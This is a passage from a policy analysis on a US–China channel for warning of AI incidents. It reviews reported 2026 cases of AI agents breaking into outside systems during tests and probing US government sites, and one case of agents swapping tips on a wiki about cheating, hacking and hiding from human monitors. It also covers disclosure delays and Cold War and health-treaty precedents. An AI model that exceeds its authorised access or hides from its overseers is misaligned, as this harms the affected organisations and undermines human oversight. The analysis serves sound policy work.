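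OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The more familiar figure of 84 days counts from 18 June, the American date of the breach, to the Australian date of the email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives those two dates.

OpenAI knew of the breach for at least 29 of the 83 days. Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He also said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and had wanted to contact technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Neither explanation is sinister, and a careful engineer in Beijing or San Francisco might reason the same way, but Australia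 lost a month in which it could have closed the hole. Kwon himself concluded that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

After the email arrived, the Australian government took another nine days to tell its own leaders. OpenAI had written to an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia saw the message for almost 36 hours. A weekend passed before the agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, informed the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out on 19 September, three months after the breach. Officials had rated the breach's impact as low, which helps explain the delay. Still, the message was accurate and offered evidence, and the recipient had no particular reason to distrust the sender. None of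 this would be guaranteed in a warning between rivals.

OpenAI says it has since become much faster. It now monitors models live during training, and an alarm sounds if one misuses the internet. Kwon told the hearing that this had allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. This is only one case, and the company reported it while apologising to parliament, but it suggests that much of the delay in the table came from a lack of monitoring, which developers could fix without waiting for a law or a treaty.

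### How the public found out

Anthropic told its victims three days after finding the breaches and published an account three days after that. Google took longer to confirm a similar incident. Its Gemini model got into the systems of three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular. An Irregular spokesperson said the firm told all the affected developers about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, at least seven weeks later, and only after The Wall Street Journal had reported them.

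Google argued that it did not need to announce the breaches because its safety checks had worked and the model had stopped each time before doing further damage. Even if that is true, the model had already entered a real company's system, and that company would probably want to know. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that a Google spokesperson said the company had notified authorities, but it gives neither a date nor the name of an authority. If Google did so promptly, its government knew well before the public, and a channel between governments would need only the government to know.

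Meta has disclosed a similar incident linked to Irregular and said its AI had not escaped from a secure test environment or carried out an advanced attack. Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, after one of its researchers resigned over safety concerns.

OpenAI also acknowledged at least one incident, which it called the "wiki incident", only after a Reuters story, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Researchers found that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a little-used German wiki, where they swapped tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The activity stopped abruptly after people or entities connected to OpenAI web addresses visited the site, according to Fortune (2026). If the visitors were OpenAI employees, someone at the company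 knew about the posts before the public did. According to Citizen Digital, OpenAI said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting this kind of behaviour.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that agents collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. It also reports that agents found access keys intended for software developers at the Department of Education, but gathered only public data there. The agents also took data from the Census Bureau.

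These were mild incidents, and both the Commission and the Department said they had found no harm. Transluce, an independent American lab that evaluates AI, reported something more serious: agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Transluce also found uncontrolled activity on sites of the Justice and Commerce Departments and of five states, including California and Texas, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* ("OpenAI's AI agents attacked the US Education Department's website"). The lab could not clearly link all of it to OpenAI, even though it was studying traffic to websites in its own country, and an investigator in China would find it even harder to tell whose agents were responsible.

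The table therefore covers only a fraction of the incidents. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving agents that acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, although many may have stayed inside the companies' own systems.

### Why are there no Chinese cases?

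Every developer in the table is American. Chinese developers may have had fewer accidents, or they may not have disclosed them.

Part of the difference may be real. The Anthropic, Google and Meta incidents all came from tests run by Irregular, and a Chinese developer that did not use the firm would have avoided that particular fault. American companies also have stronger models, which are more likely to find their way out of a test. The Hugging Face break-in took unusual skill. But Anthropic says its models used basic techniques, and Kwon called the Medicare breach "not super sophisticated", so somewhat weaker models could probably have done the same in those cases.

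The American record gives good reason to suspect that Chinese developers have had accidents they did not disclose. On 15 July, the day before Hugging Face's announcement, the public knew of none of the break-ins in the table, although American AI agents had already got into outside systems in April, May, June and July. To anyone relying on public reports, American developers then seemed to have had no such accidents, just as Chinese developers do now. The facts came out because a victim published them, one company's admission prompted another to search its records, and reporters and outside researchers found things that companies had not announced. Chinese journalists have much less freedom to pursue such a story, and a Chinese victim might have good reasons not to embarrass a national champion. The difference between the two countries' public records is therefore probably due more to less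 disclosure in China than to fewer accidents there, though nobody outside the Chinese companies can say how much more.

A lack of public reports does not prove that the Chinese government is uninformed. A Chinese developer could have told officials in Beijing about an accident, and both could have preferred not to make it public. Even in Australia, the security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent.

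Chinese officials can already read long technical accounts of American AI accidents, but U.S. officials have nothing similar from China. The United States would therefore probably learn more from a notification channel if both sides used it honestly. It would also have more trouble interpreting China's silence, because it has no record of Chinese disclosures to compare it with.

### When the misuse was deliberate

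In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it called GTG-1002 and attributed to hackers backed by the Chinese state. According to California Insider's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*, Anthropic said the hackers had used its technology to try to get into about 30 companies and government agencies around the world, and had succeeded in a few cases.

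Here the developer detected the misuse, but in the accidents of 2026 developers often missed what their own agents were doing. One likely reason is that Anthropic and OpenAI monitored their customers more closely than their own tests. The hackers were using a service that Anthropic monitored for abuse. The models in its cybersecurity tests ran without the monitoring and filters that it applies to public models, because the aim was to measure everything they could do. OpenAI's tests also ran without its usual safeguards. When the company later ran its products' automatic review system on records of the Hugging Face incident, the system flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions.

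If Anthropic's attribution was right, GTG-1002 was a state operation, and Washington could have used a U.S.–China channel only to complain. Anthropic could at least see the hackers' activity because it ran the model they used, but no developer could have seen it if the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers.

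## How have rival states warned each other of accidents before?

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and first promised to warn each other of accidents in 1971. Some later promises still hold between Washington and Moscow. Governments have been most reliable about announcing planned missile tests, which they lose little by disclosing. They have disclosed much less about accidents. Contact between Washington and Beijing has broken down in more than one crisis.

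Some of these arrangements don't oblige a government to say anything at all.

| Arrangement | What a government must tell | How soon | By what line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 U.S.–Soviet hotline | Nothing in particular | No deadline | Teletype between the two leaders |
| 1971 U.S.–Soviet accident agreement | Incidents that might set off a nuclear weapon; interference with missile warning systems; some missile launches | Immediately; launches in advance | The hotline, for urgent messages |
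| 1988 U.S.–Soviet launch agreement | Every launch of a long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile | At least 24 hours before | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers |
| 2013 U.S.–Russia cyber measures | Nothing in particular; either side may ask about an incident | No deadline | The same centers, plus a technical link and a voice line |
| 1986 nuclear accident convention | Accidents whose radiation could matter for safety in another country | "Forthwith" | Directly, or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
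| International Health Regulations (2005) | Events that may be an international health emergency | Within 24 hours of assessing them | A national office to the World Health Organization (WHO) |
| 2008 U.S.–China Defense Telephone Link | Nothing in particular | 48 hours' notice of a call, except in emergencies | Between the defence ministries |
| 2015 U.S.–China cyber agreement | Answers to requests about malicious cyber activity | "Timely" | Law-enforcement contacts and a hotline |

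### The Cold War agreements

The 1963 hotline linked Washington and Moscow by telegraph cable, with a radio circuit as backup. Each government had to keep its end running and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The United States had argued in a December 1962 working paper, quoted in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, that there was no need to list in advance the situations in which the leaders might use the link. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, Washington used it to explain its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean, which Moscow might have misread. The leaders used it again during the 1973 war.

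The agreement of 30 September 1971 is the closest Cold War precedent for an AI incident warning. *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a study for the research institute Pacific Forum (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), describes its main duties. Each side must immediately report any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and the weapon's owner must also try to make it harmless. A country that detects interference with its missile warning systems must also report it, though it may not know whether the other side is responsible. An AI agreement could include a similar duty, so that a government that found an unknown intruder in its power grid would have to ask the other side about it before retaliating.

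There is little public evidence of how governments have used the accident clause. The best example of such a warning is from October 1986, when a fire broke out on a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles in the Atlantic near Bermuda. Mikhail Gorbachev told President Reagan about the fire and assured him there was no danger of a nuclear explosion or an accidental launch. He may have been thinking less of the 1971 agreement than of the Chernobyl disaster five months earlier, which Moscow had handled very badly. The Americans could also watch the submarine themselves, so they did not have to rely on his word.

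The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987 are a more routine channel. The American center is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence, according to the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, published by the State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance. The centers mainly pass on notifications that other agreements require, in formats settled beforehand. The bureau explains that they were never meant to manage crises.

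Three clauses would suit a channel for AI incidents. The first lets either side send messages that no agreement requires, "as a display of good will". The second keeps messages confidential unless both sides agree otherwise. The third requires the staffs of the two centers to meet at least once a year to discuss how the system is working. The September 2026 texts on AI contain none of these clauses.

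The centers soon began carrying notices of missile launches as well. The May 1988 *Agreement on Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles*, reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists, requires each side to announce the planned date, launch area and impact area of every such launch. A notice stays valid for four days, so a short delay doesn't require a new one. For a submarine launch, the sender need only give the launch area as a sea, a bay or roughly a quarter of an ocean. This lets the other side recognise a test without being able to find the submarine. A notification about an intruding AI agent would similarly need enough detail to identify the agent, while revealing as little as possible about how the developer's model works.

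Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption of these notices since 1988. They contrast this with a far more ambitious 2000 plan for a joint center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would have shared live data from their early-warning systems. The center never opened because the two governments disagreed over missile defence, funding, liability and tax. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail.

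Purely voluntary notices have been less durable. In 2010 The Moscow Times reported that Russia had voluntarily announced missile and satellite launches for years, but had stopped two years earlier because the United States and other countries were not doing the same.

The 1988 agreement succeeded in large part because missile tests are scheduled in advance and hard to hide. The other side's satellites and radars will probably detect a launch anyway, so staying silent would gain a government little and might frighten a nuclear-armed rival. AI accidents can't be announced in advance, and the victim may never notice them. The launch notices show that Washington and Moscow could keep a notification office running reliably through decades of hostility, but they are weak evidence that either would volunteer news of a mistake the other couldn't see.

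A notice can also fail because it doesn't reach the right people. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but nobody told the Russian radar crews, and Russian officers mistook the rocket for an American missile launched from a submarine.

After years of collisions, near misses and harassment between their ships and aircraft, Washington and Moscow signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972. They left it largely to their navies, which negotiated it and still run it. Alberque and colleagues think this distance from politics may be why it has survived. If they are right, a channel for AI incidents might last longer if it were staffed by engineers rather than trade negotiators.

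### The same lines for cyber incidents

In June 2013 the United States and Russia extended these arrangements to computer networks. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes three channels. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical details of malware that seemed to come from each other's territory. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would carry formal questions about serious incidents. A voice line would connect a senior official in the White House with one in the Kremlin.

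The U.S.–Russia cyber agreement is the closest existing model for a U.S.–China AI channel. It gives engineers, who need to trade server addresses quickly, a separate channel from officials, who need to ask whether an intrusion was intended. It also allows for the victim often being the first to speak. But neither side had to volunteer information, and relations soon worsened. In 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, Washington suspended the wider commission that included the new cyber working group, although the line between the two countries' nuclear risk reduction centers stayed open.

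The first known use of the cyber link was to accuse Moscow of interfering in the American presidential election and warn it against doing so. The Obama administration sent the message on 31 October 2016, eight days before the vote. It seems to have gone by e-mail through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, according to *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016), a post on the blog Electrospaces, although Lonergan, in War on the Rocks, says that Obama used the hotline, and news reports spoke of a "red phone". NBC News quoted part of the message: "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace."

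An American official called Russia's reply "noncommittal", according to CyberScoop. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the activity against state election systems "seemed to have curtailed". The message might have caused this, but so might a public American accusation on 7 October or the election being nearly over. The episode shows that the line worked technically, but it gives almost no evidence of whether Russia would have used it to admit an accident.

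### Chernobyl and the duty to answer for private companies

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing about it until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had set off radiation alarms and Sweden had begun asking questions. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The United States and China are both parties to it.

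The convention covers accidents at a state's own facilities and at those of "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control". A government must therefore report an accident even if a private company owns the reactor. It must notify the countries that radiation may reach and the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. The first notice gives the time, place and nature of the accident. The government must then share what it knows about the cause, the release of radioactive material and the likely course of events, and answer requests for more information. Each state must also name a contact point that is available at all hours.

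The clause on private companies is the most useful provision for AI in any of these treaties, because companies run nearly all the relevant systems. But the clause binds only the state, and the convention doesn't specify how operators must inform their governments. Countries could leave that to their nuclear regulators, which already had inspectors and powers over every plant. Without equivalent rules for AI developers, the same clause would require governments to report incidents they didn't know about.

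The Fukushima accident of March 2011 tested the convention at a privately owned plant. Japan was in contact with the IAEA within hours of the earthquake. Three weeks later the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, began releasing slightly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea complained that nobody had told it beforehand. Japan had been open about the disaster, which was already on television worldwide, but was careless about telling its neighbors of the smaller decision to release the water.

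In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. No government reported an accident. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, but Russia denied that the plant was the source. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so Russia could perhaps have argued that the event fell below the convention's notification threshold. A threshold based on harm abroad gives the country where the accident happened a reason to judge the harm small.

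Even so, Europe knew in 1986 that something had happened, because radioactive material crossed borders and could be detected there. A government that stays silent about such an accident risks being found out. An AI agent that enters a foreign network may also leave traces, but someone has to look for them, and most of the victims in the 2026 cases had not.

### A decision chart for disease outbreaks

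The International Health Regulations deal with events that nobody can list in advance. The current version, which governments adopted in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, requires a country to assess reports of urgent health events within 48 hours. If an event may be an international emergency, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing it.

Officials use a chart to decide whether an event requires notification. Four diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always do. For any other worrying event, officials consider whether its impact on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread across borders, and whether it could well lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the government must notify. This rule applies even when the government doesn't know what the disease is. A similar rule would also help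 with an AI agent whose behaviour engineers don't yet understand.

The WHO can also act on reports from doctors, journalists or other countries without waiting for the government concerned. It can ask that government to verify the reports, and the government must send a first reply or acknowledgement within 24 hours.

COVID-19 tested these rules in China. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's China office picked up a notice about pneumonia cases from the website of Wuhan's health commission. It asked for verification on 1 January, and Chinese officials supplied information on 3 January. After SARS, China had built a computer system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to Beijing, but local officials in Wuhan kept cases out of it. Police also reprimanded a doctor who had warned his colleagues. The rules covered every step from the hospital to the WHO, but information was still held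 up at the local level, where people had reason to fear reporting bad news.

The regulations also failed to protect a country that complied with them. South Africa reported a new variant of the virus, soon named omicron, on 24 November 2021. Within days, Britain, the European Union and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that the world was punishing it for good science. The regulations discourage excessive restrictions but provide no way to stop them. A Chinese developer that expected an honest report to bring American sanctions, or an American developer that expected one to bring a ban in China, would have reason not to report.

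### The U.S.–China phone lines

The United States and China have had a hotline between their presidents since 1998 and one between their militaries since 2008. They added hotlines for space and cyber security in 2015. Alberque and colleagues call the record mixed. The two militaries held successful calls in 2018, and China initiated a call for the first time in 2019, but many other attempted calls failed.

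Two of the failures followed accidents, or what one side called an accident. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed without permission at a Chinese base. American diplomats in Beijing could not reach a senior official by phone for much of the day. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, and each government blamed the other's pilot.

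In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Beijing declined, saying Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call. China had cut off most senior military contact the previous August, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and did not restore it until Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

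Before Austin's request, China had said publicly that the balloon was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that had been blown off course by the wind, and it had expressed regret. Washington did not believe this. American officials later thought that the wind might have carried the balloon over the United States, but they still considered it a spying device. The roles were reversed in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States said that it had used faulty maps, an explanation many people in China have never accepted. Jiang Zemin, then China's president, did not take President Clinton's call for about a week.

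These cases cast serious doubt on the idea that a channel will calm a crisis. In 1999 and 2023, the government responsible offered an innocent explanation that the other side found implausible. A faster phone line would not have made the explanations more believable, but maps, flight data or access to the wreckage might have.

China has also resisted agreements with firm obligations. It refused to negotiate an equivalent of the Incidents at Sea Agreement, saying that such a pact would imply the two countries were adversaries, as the Americans and Soviets had been. A 2014 memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities is non-binding and doesn't specify any activity that either side must announce. In a report quoted by Alberque and colleagues, the Pentagon argues that Beijing treats military contacts as a way to "punish or reward" Washington. That is one side's view, but the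 August 2022 cut-off is consistent with it.

But Beijing's position is not fixed. China agreed in 2009 to exchange launch notices with Russia. In September 2024 it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific for the first time since 1980, and it told several governments beforehand, including the United States. Alberque and colleagues suspect that China worried about how its neighbours would react to such an unusual test. They also suggest that it has avoided a standing arrangement with Washington because a notice could reveal to American intelligence where and when to look. Chinese officials could fear the same from reporting an accident at one of their leading AI companies.

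### Did the 2015 cyber agreement work?

In September 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets and other intellectual property for commercial gain. They also promised timely answers when the other side asked for help with malicious cyber activity, and set up regular ministerial talks and a hotline for cases that stalled.

Security companies then recorded far fewer attacks by groups in China. 杨 and 张 cite analysts who said the fall had begun before the agreement and might reflect a reorganisation of China's military and cyber agencies. The American security company FireEye dated its start to mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. In May 2014 the United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking. A change in method could also explain part of the drop, because security companies would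 detect fewer attacks by fewer, more skilful intruders.

The timing rules out the agreement as the only cause of the decline in attacks. The agreement could still have kept the number down afterwards, or have been a concession Xi made to avoid the sanctions that Washington was threatening before his visit. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise, which suggests that any effect was temporary. Nobody can know how many attacks there would have been without the agreement, and the count includes only detected attacks.

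The promise to answer requests matters more for an AI channel than the promise not to steal. The ministers' talks met three times by the end of 2016, and a successor met once, in October 2017, before the contacts lapsed. Although the arrangement had named officials and a schedule, it lasted only about two years, through one change of president.

### Does international law already require a warning?

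A government might owe its rival a warning even without an agreement about AI. The usual starting point is the Corfu Channel case, which began in October 1946 when two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. In 1949 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, held Albania responsible, although Britain had not proved who laid the mines. The court reasoned that Albania must have known about them because it had kept a close watch on the strait, and that it should have warned approaching ships. The judges based this duty partly on "elementary considerations of humanity" and partly on the broader principle that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

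In 1986 the same court ruled that the United States had breached its duty to warn, because its agents had mined Nicaraguan harbours and it had not told ships where the mines were. The United States rejected the court's jurisdiction in that case.

A government that knows an AI agent is loose in a foreign power grid seems to be in a position similar to Albania's. The danger is hidden and may kill people, and one state has the information that could prevent the harm. The comparison fails if the government does not know. The judges refused to infer Albania's knowledge merely from its control of its own waters, and relied on evidence that it had been watching them. Because a victim often can't collect proof in another country, they allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence, provided that it left no reasonable doubt. China would struggle to prove to that standard what a company in San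 Francisco had told officials in Washington.

If a state must warn others only of incidents it knows about, it also has a reason not to find out about them. A government that requires its developers to report incidents will know about more of them, and so may have to give more warnings, than one that doesn't. Some lawyers would close this loophole by holding a state responsible for what it should have known, but they disagree about, among other things, how much a government should know about private computers.

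States also disagree more broadly about "due diligence", the idea that a state must take reasonable steps to stop serious harm to others from its territory. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan say this duty binds states in cyberspace. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough evidence, in what states do and what they believe the law requires, to call it a general legal obligation. Britain and Israel have taken similar positions. In 2015 a United Nations group that included American and Chinese experts agreed only to a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts.

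Even if due diligence is binding, it might not require a warning. A government that quietly made a developer shut down its agent could claim to have taken reasonable steps, even if it never explained the intrusion to the victim. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, included an express duty to notify other states of emergencies in its 2001 draft articles on harm that crosses borders. Those articles have never become a treaty, and they cover dangerous activities with physical consequences. A blackout is physical, but lawyers could dispute whether the drafters meant to include one caused by software.

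The Corfu Channel duty gives a reasonable argument in the narrow case where a government knows of a danger to life and keeps quiet. It is too uncertain to base a warning system on, and the U.S. position on due diligence makes it hard for Washington to demand more of China.

### Missiles or pathogens?

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, argues that nuclear weapons are the wrong precedent for judging the September agreement. A few states hold nuclear weapons in known places and under a chain of command, which is not true of most AI risk. AI capability also spreads through ordinary commerce. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access many models, Chinese models rose from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. Yang also complains that the new channel was, by several accounts, only an open line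 between Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, with no standing technical staff.

Nuclear experts have similar doubts about comparing AI to nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists in Washington that February. They pointed to the role of private companies in AI and to its uncertain, widely spread dangers, whereas governments understand fairly well what nuclear weapons do. The federation suggests modest confidence-building measures and ways of reporting incidents, and warns against assuming that the treaties limiting the spread of nuclear weapons can easily be copied for AI.

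Yang is right about open-weight models, since a direct line between two capitals leaves out nearly everyone who might run such a model. A network that gathered reports from many countries and sent out technical advice would be more useful for these models. The health regulations also realistically assume that a government learns of trouble from others, such as hospitals or, in the case of AI, developers.

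But a virus does not look like a military operation. A new disease in Shanghai may cause anger and suspicion, but no general has to decide within minutes whether to respond with force. When an American AI agent turns up in a Chinese power grid, Beijing urgently needs to know whether Washington sent it, and only Washington can answer for its own forces. The Cold War agreements dealt with that question, and the 2013 cyber measures adapted them to computer networks. For accidents of this kind, a direct line between the two governments is the better model, even though a private company caused the accident.

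The pathogen model also has practical problems. It depends on an international organisation that both countries trust, and the United States left the WHO in January 2026. Scientists can publish a virus's genome, which other laboratories can use to make tests and vaccines. But a similar record of an AI break-in might include the software flaws the agent exploited, which an attacker could use the same day. Officials would have to share such details privately with the victim first, as the 2013 arrangement for malware allowed.

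Parts of both models can be combined. The nuclear accident convention makes a government answer for its companies, and the risk reduction centers use trained staff and agreed formats. Washington and Beijing could also adopt the right, found in the health regulations, to ask about an incident reported by a journalist or a victim, with a first reply due within 24 hours. This right would suit AI particularly well because in 2026 outsiders often reported incidents before the developer did.

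## Which AI incidents should trigger a warning?

Neither government has said which AI incidents should trigger a warning. Experts in both countries have suggested different tests. Some say a government should send a warning as soon as an AI agent enters a computer system without permission, while others would wait for serious damage. The incidents of 2026 support using the early test when an agent enters the other country's systems, because most of the known break-ins did too little visible damage to trigger a warning under the later one.

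Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked in The Straits Times whether the agreed text would count a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash as an incident. So far, the text neither includes nor excludes any of them. Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries also don't share an understanding of how to respond to a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

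### Break-ins, damage or intent

Three experts who spoke to VOA about the channel each start from a different feature of an incident.

Paul Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Engineers can usually confirm this from their records, and governments wouldn't have to wait for damage before giving a warning. But the test is very broad and, read literally, would require Washington to tell Beijing that an American company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, another American company.

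Kyle Chan's test is much stricter because it requires serious physical or economic harm. Few officials would dispute that his example, a disabled hospital, warrants a call. But the test would exclude nearly every known case from 2026, including the breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal, whose impact Australian officials rated as low.

Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. If an incident affected nuclear command systems or something similarly critical, she would want the news to reach both leaders quickly. The government sending a warning can use her distinction because it can ask its own developers whether they were running a test. The victim's government can't, because it still needs to find out whether the intrusion was an accident. The decision to send a warning therefore shouldn't depend on the cause,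 but the sender should report the cause as soon as it knows it.

### More detailed proposals

Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, wrote one of the fuller plans after the Beijing summit in May. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary channel for malfunctions, loss of control, misuse by non-state actors, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders. It would leave clearly hostile acts by a state to other channels.

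Their definition of an incident is much narrower than that list suggests. The event must be sudden and must endanger life or property in a way that "requires an urgent large-scale response". An agent copying files from a statistics portal would fall well short, and the Hugging Face break-in might too.

An undated policy memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, instead sets numerical thresholds. A government would report within 48 hours if an AI system killed or seriously harmed more than one person, caused losses above $200,000, or seriously breached or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. Officials could apply these thresholds quickly, but they are very low and cover incidents with no effect abroad. If a self-driving taxi badly injured two people in Phoenix, the U.S. would have to notify China. If investigation costs count as losses,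 almost any large incident would qualify, since OpenAI's search of its old records costs more than $400,000 a day.

Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, would go further and cover military as well as civilian systems. In one example, an American autonomous system loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington wants to tell the Chinese military that the system's actions are unintended. In another, China learns that a model from a third country is accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Ruhl also suggests that the two governments announce major training runs and new AI-enabled weapons in advance, much as the 1971 U.S.–Soviet agreement required notice of some missile launches. Such announcements would reveal a country's plans even when nothing had gone wrong, so governments are much less likely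 to make them than to warn each other of accidents.

Chinese scholars have been less specific about triggers. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls for stronger communication about "major AI incidents" but sets no threshold. Sun Chenghao, of the security studies centre at Tsinghua University, wants the two countries to develop risk tiers and classifications that many other countries could also accept. His list of shared risks includes loss of control, biological weapons and deepfakes that erode social trust. An American official would probably accept most of that list but object to a duty to warn China about deepfakes, because such a duty could draw the United States into disputes over political speech.

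Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* makes shared definitions the first task of a standing dialogue, ahead of notification procedures. The two countries can build on the unofficial talks between Tsinghua's centre and the Brookings Institution, which have run for 14 rounds since 2019 and produced three reports on AI terminology. But a complete set of definitions could take years. It would be quicker to start by agreeing on a few examples that always trigger a warning, as the health regulations do with smallpox and SARS, and leave the harder cases for later.

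### What published definitions would cover

The most developed international definition comes from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that China has not joined. Its experts and officials took more than 18 months to agree on it. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and certain other legal rights, or property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so is an "AI hazard".

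*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) classifies near misses as hazards. If the two governments adopted the OECD's terms, an American AI agent that entered the control network of a Chinese power grid and left without changing anything might count as a hazard rather than an incident. A channel for "AI incidents" would then not cover it, even though it is among the events most likely to alarm Beijing.

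The same definition is far too broad in other ways, because it covers damage to a person's reputation, hate speech and breaches of intellectual property rights. Washington could therefore call distillation by Chinese developers an AI incident, Beijing would deny it, and the channel would become another place to argue about trade.

The OECD's higher category, the "serious AI incident", is also a poor threshold for notification. It covers disruption to critical infrastructure only if the disruption is both serious and irreversible, so a two-day blackout that engineers then repaired might not qualify unless it caused deaths. The OECD wrote these terms so that countries could record and learn from failures, and left each country to decide which incidents to address. The terms are still useful vocabulary for the talks.

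### Waiting for harm

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed alternative. It draws eight criteria from AI laws and from fields such as health, aviation and finance, and arranges them in a flowchart. Someone assessing an incident asks, among other things, whether AI helped cause it, how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders and whether the damage is permanent. The answers determine whether to escalate the incident internationally, send a lower-level alert, or take no international action.

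Some events can be escalated without answering most of these questions. Gomez and colleagues would escalate immediately, without requiring proof of harm, if an AI system gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone stole the parameters of a dangerous model, or if a system escaped its developer's control. The incident involving OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face would probably have counted as a loss of control, regardless of how much damage they did.

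They argue against waiting for confirmed harm because no single party sees the whole event. A developer may discover that someone has copied a model, but it can't follow what the thief does next. A hospital attacked with that model months later sees the harm but doesn't know about the theft. If the rule requires confirmed harm, the developer has nothing to report and the hospital gets no warning.

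The framework was less clear-cut when Gomez and colleagues tried it on ten reported incidents. They judged that five warranted escalation, two an alert and three no action. The sample is small, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the cases differently. They also designed the framework for countries that want to help each other contain a problem. Rivals may want that too, but each will also study the other's messages for weaknesses.

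### How sure must the sender be?

Early in an incident, officials may not know how bad it is. Gomez and colleagues suggest acting on the worst case that fits the first report. They define D as the share of the change since before the incident that nobody can reverse, from 0 if everything can be restored to 1 if nothing can. Assessors would estimate D separately for stopping the harm, regaining control of the system, repairing the technology and repairing the effects on society. They would use the highest value that the evidence allows to decide whether to escalate, then revise it as they learn more.

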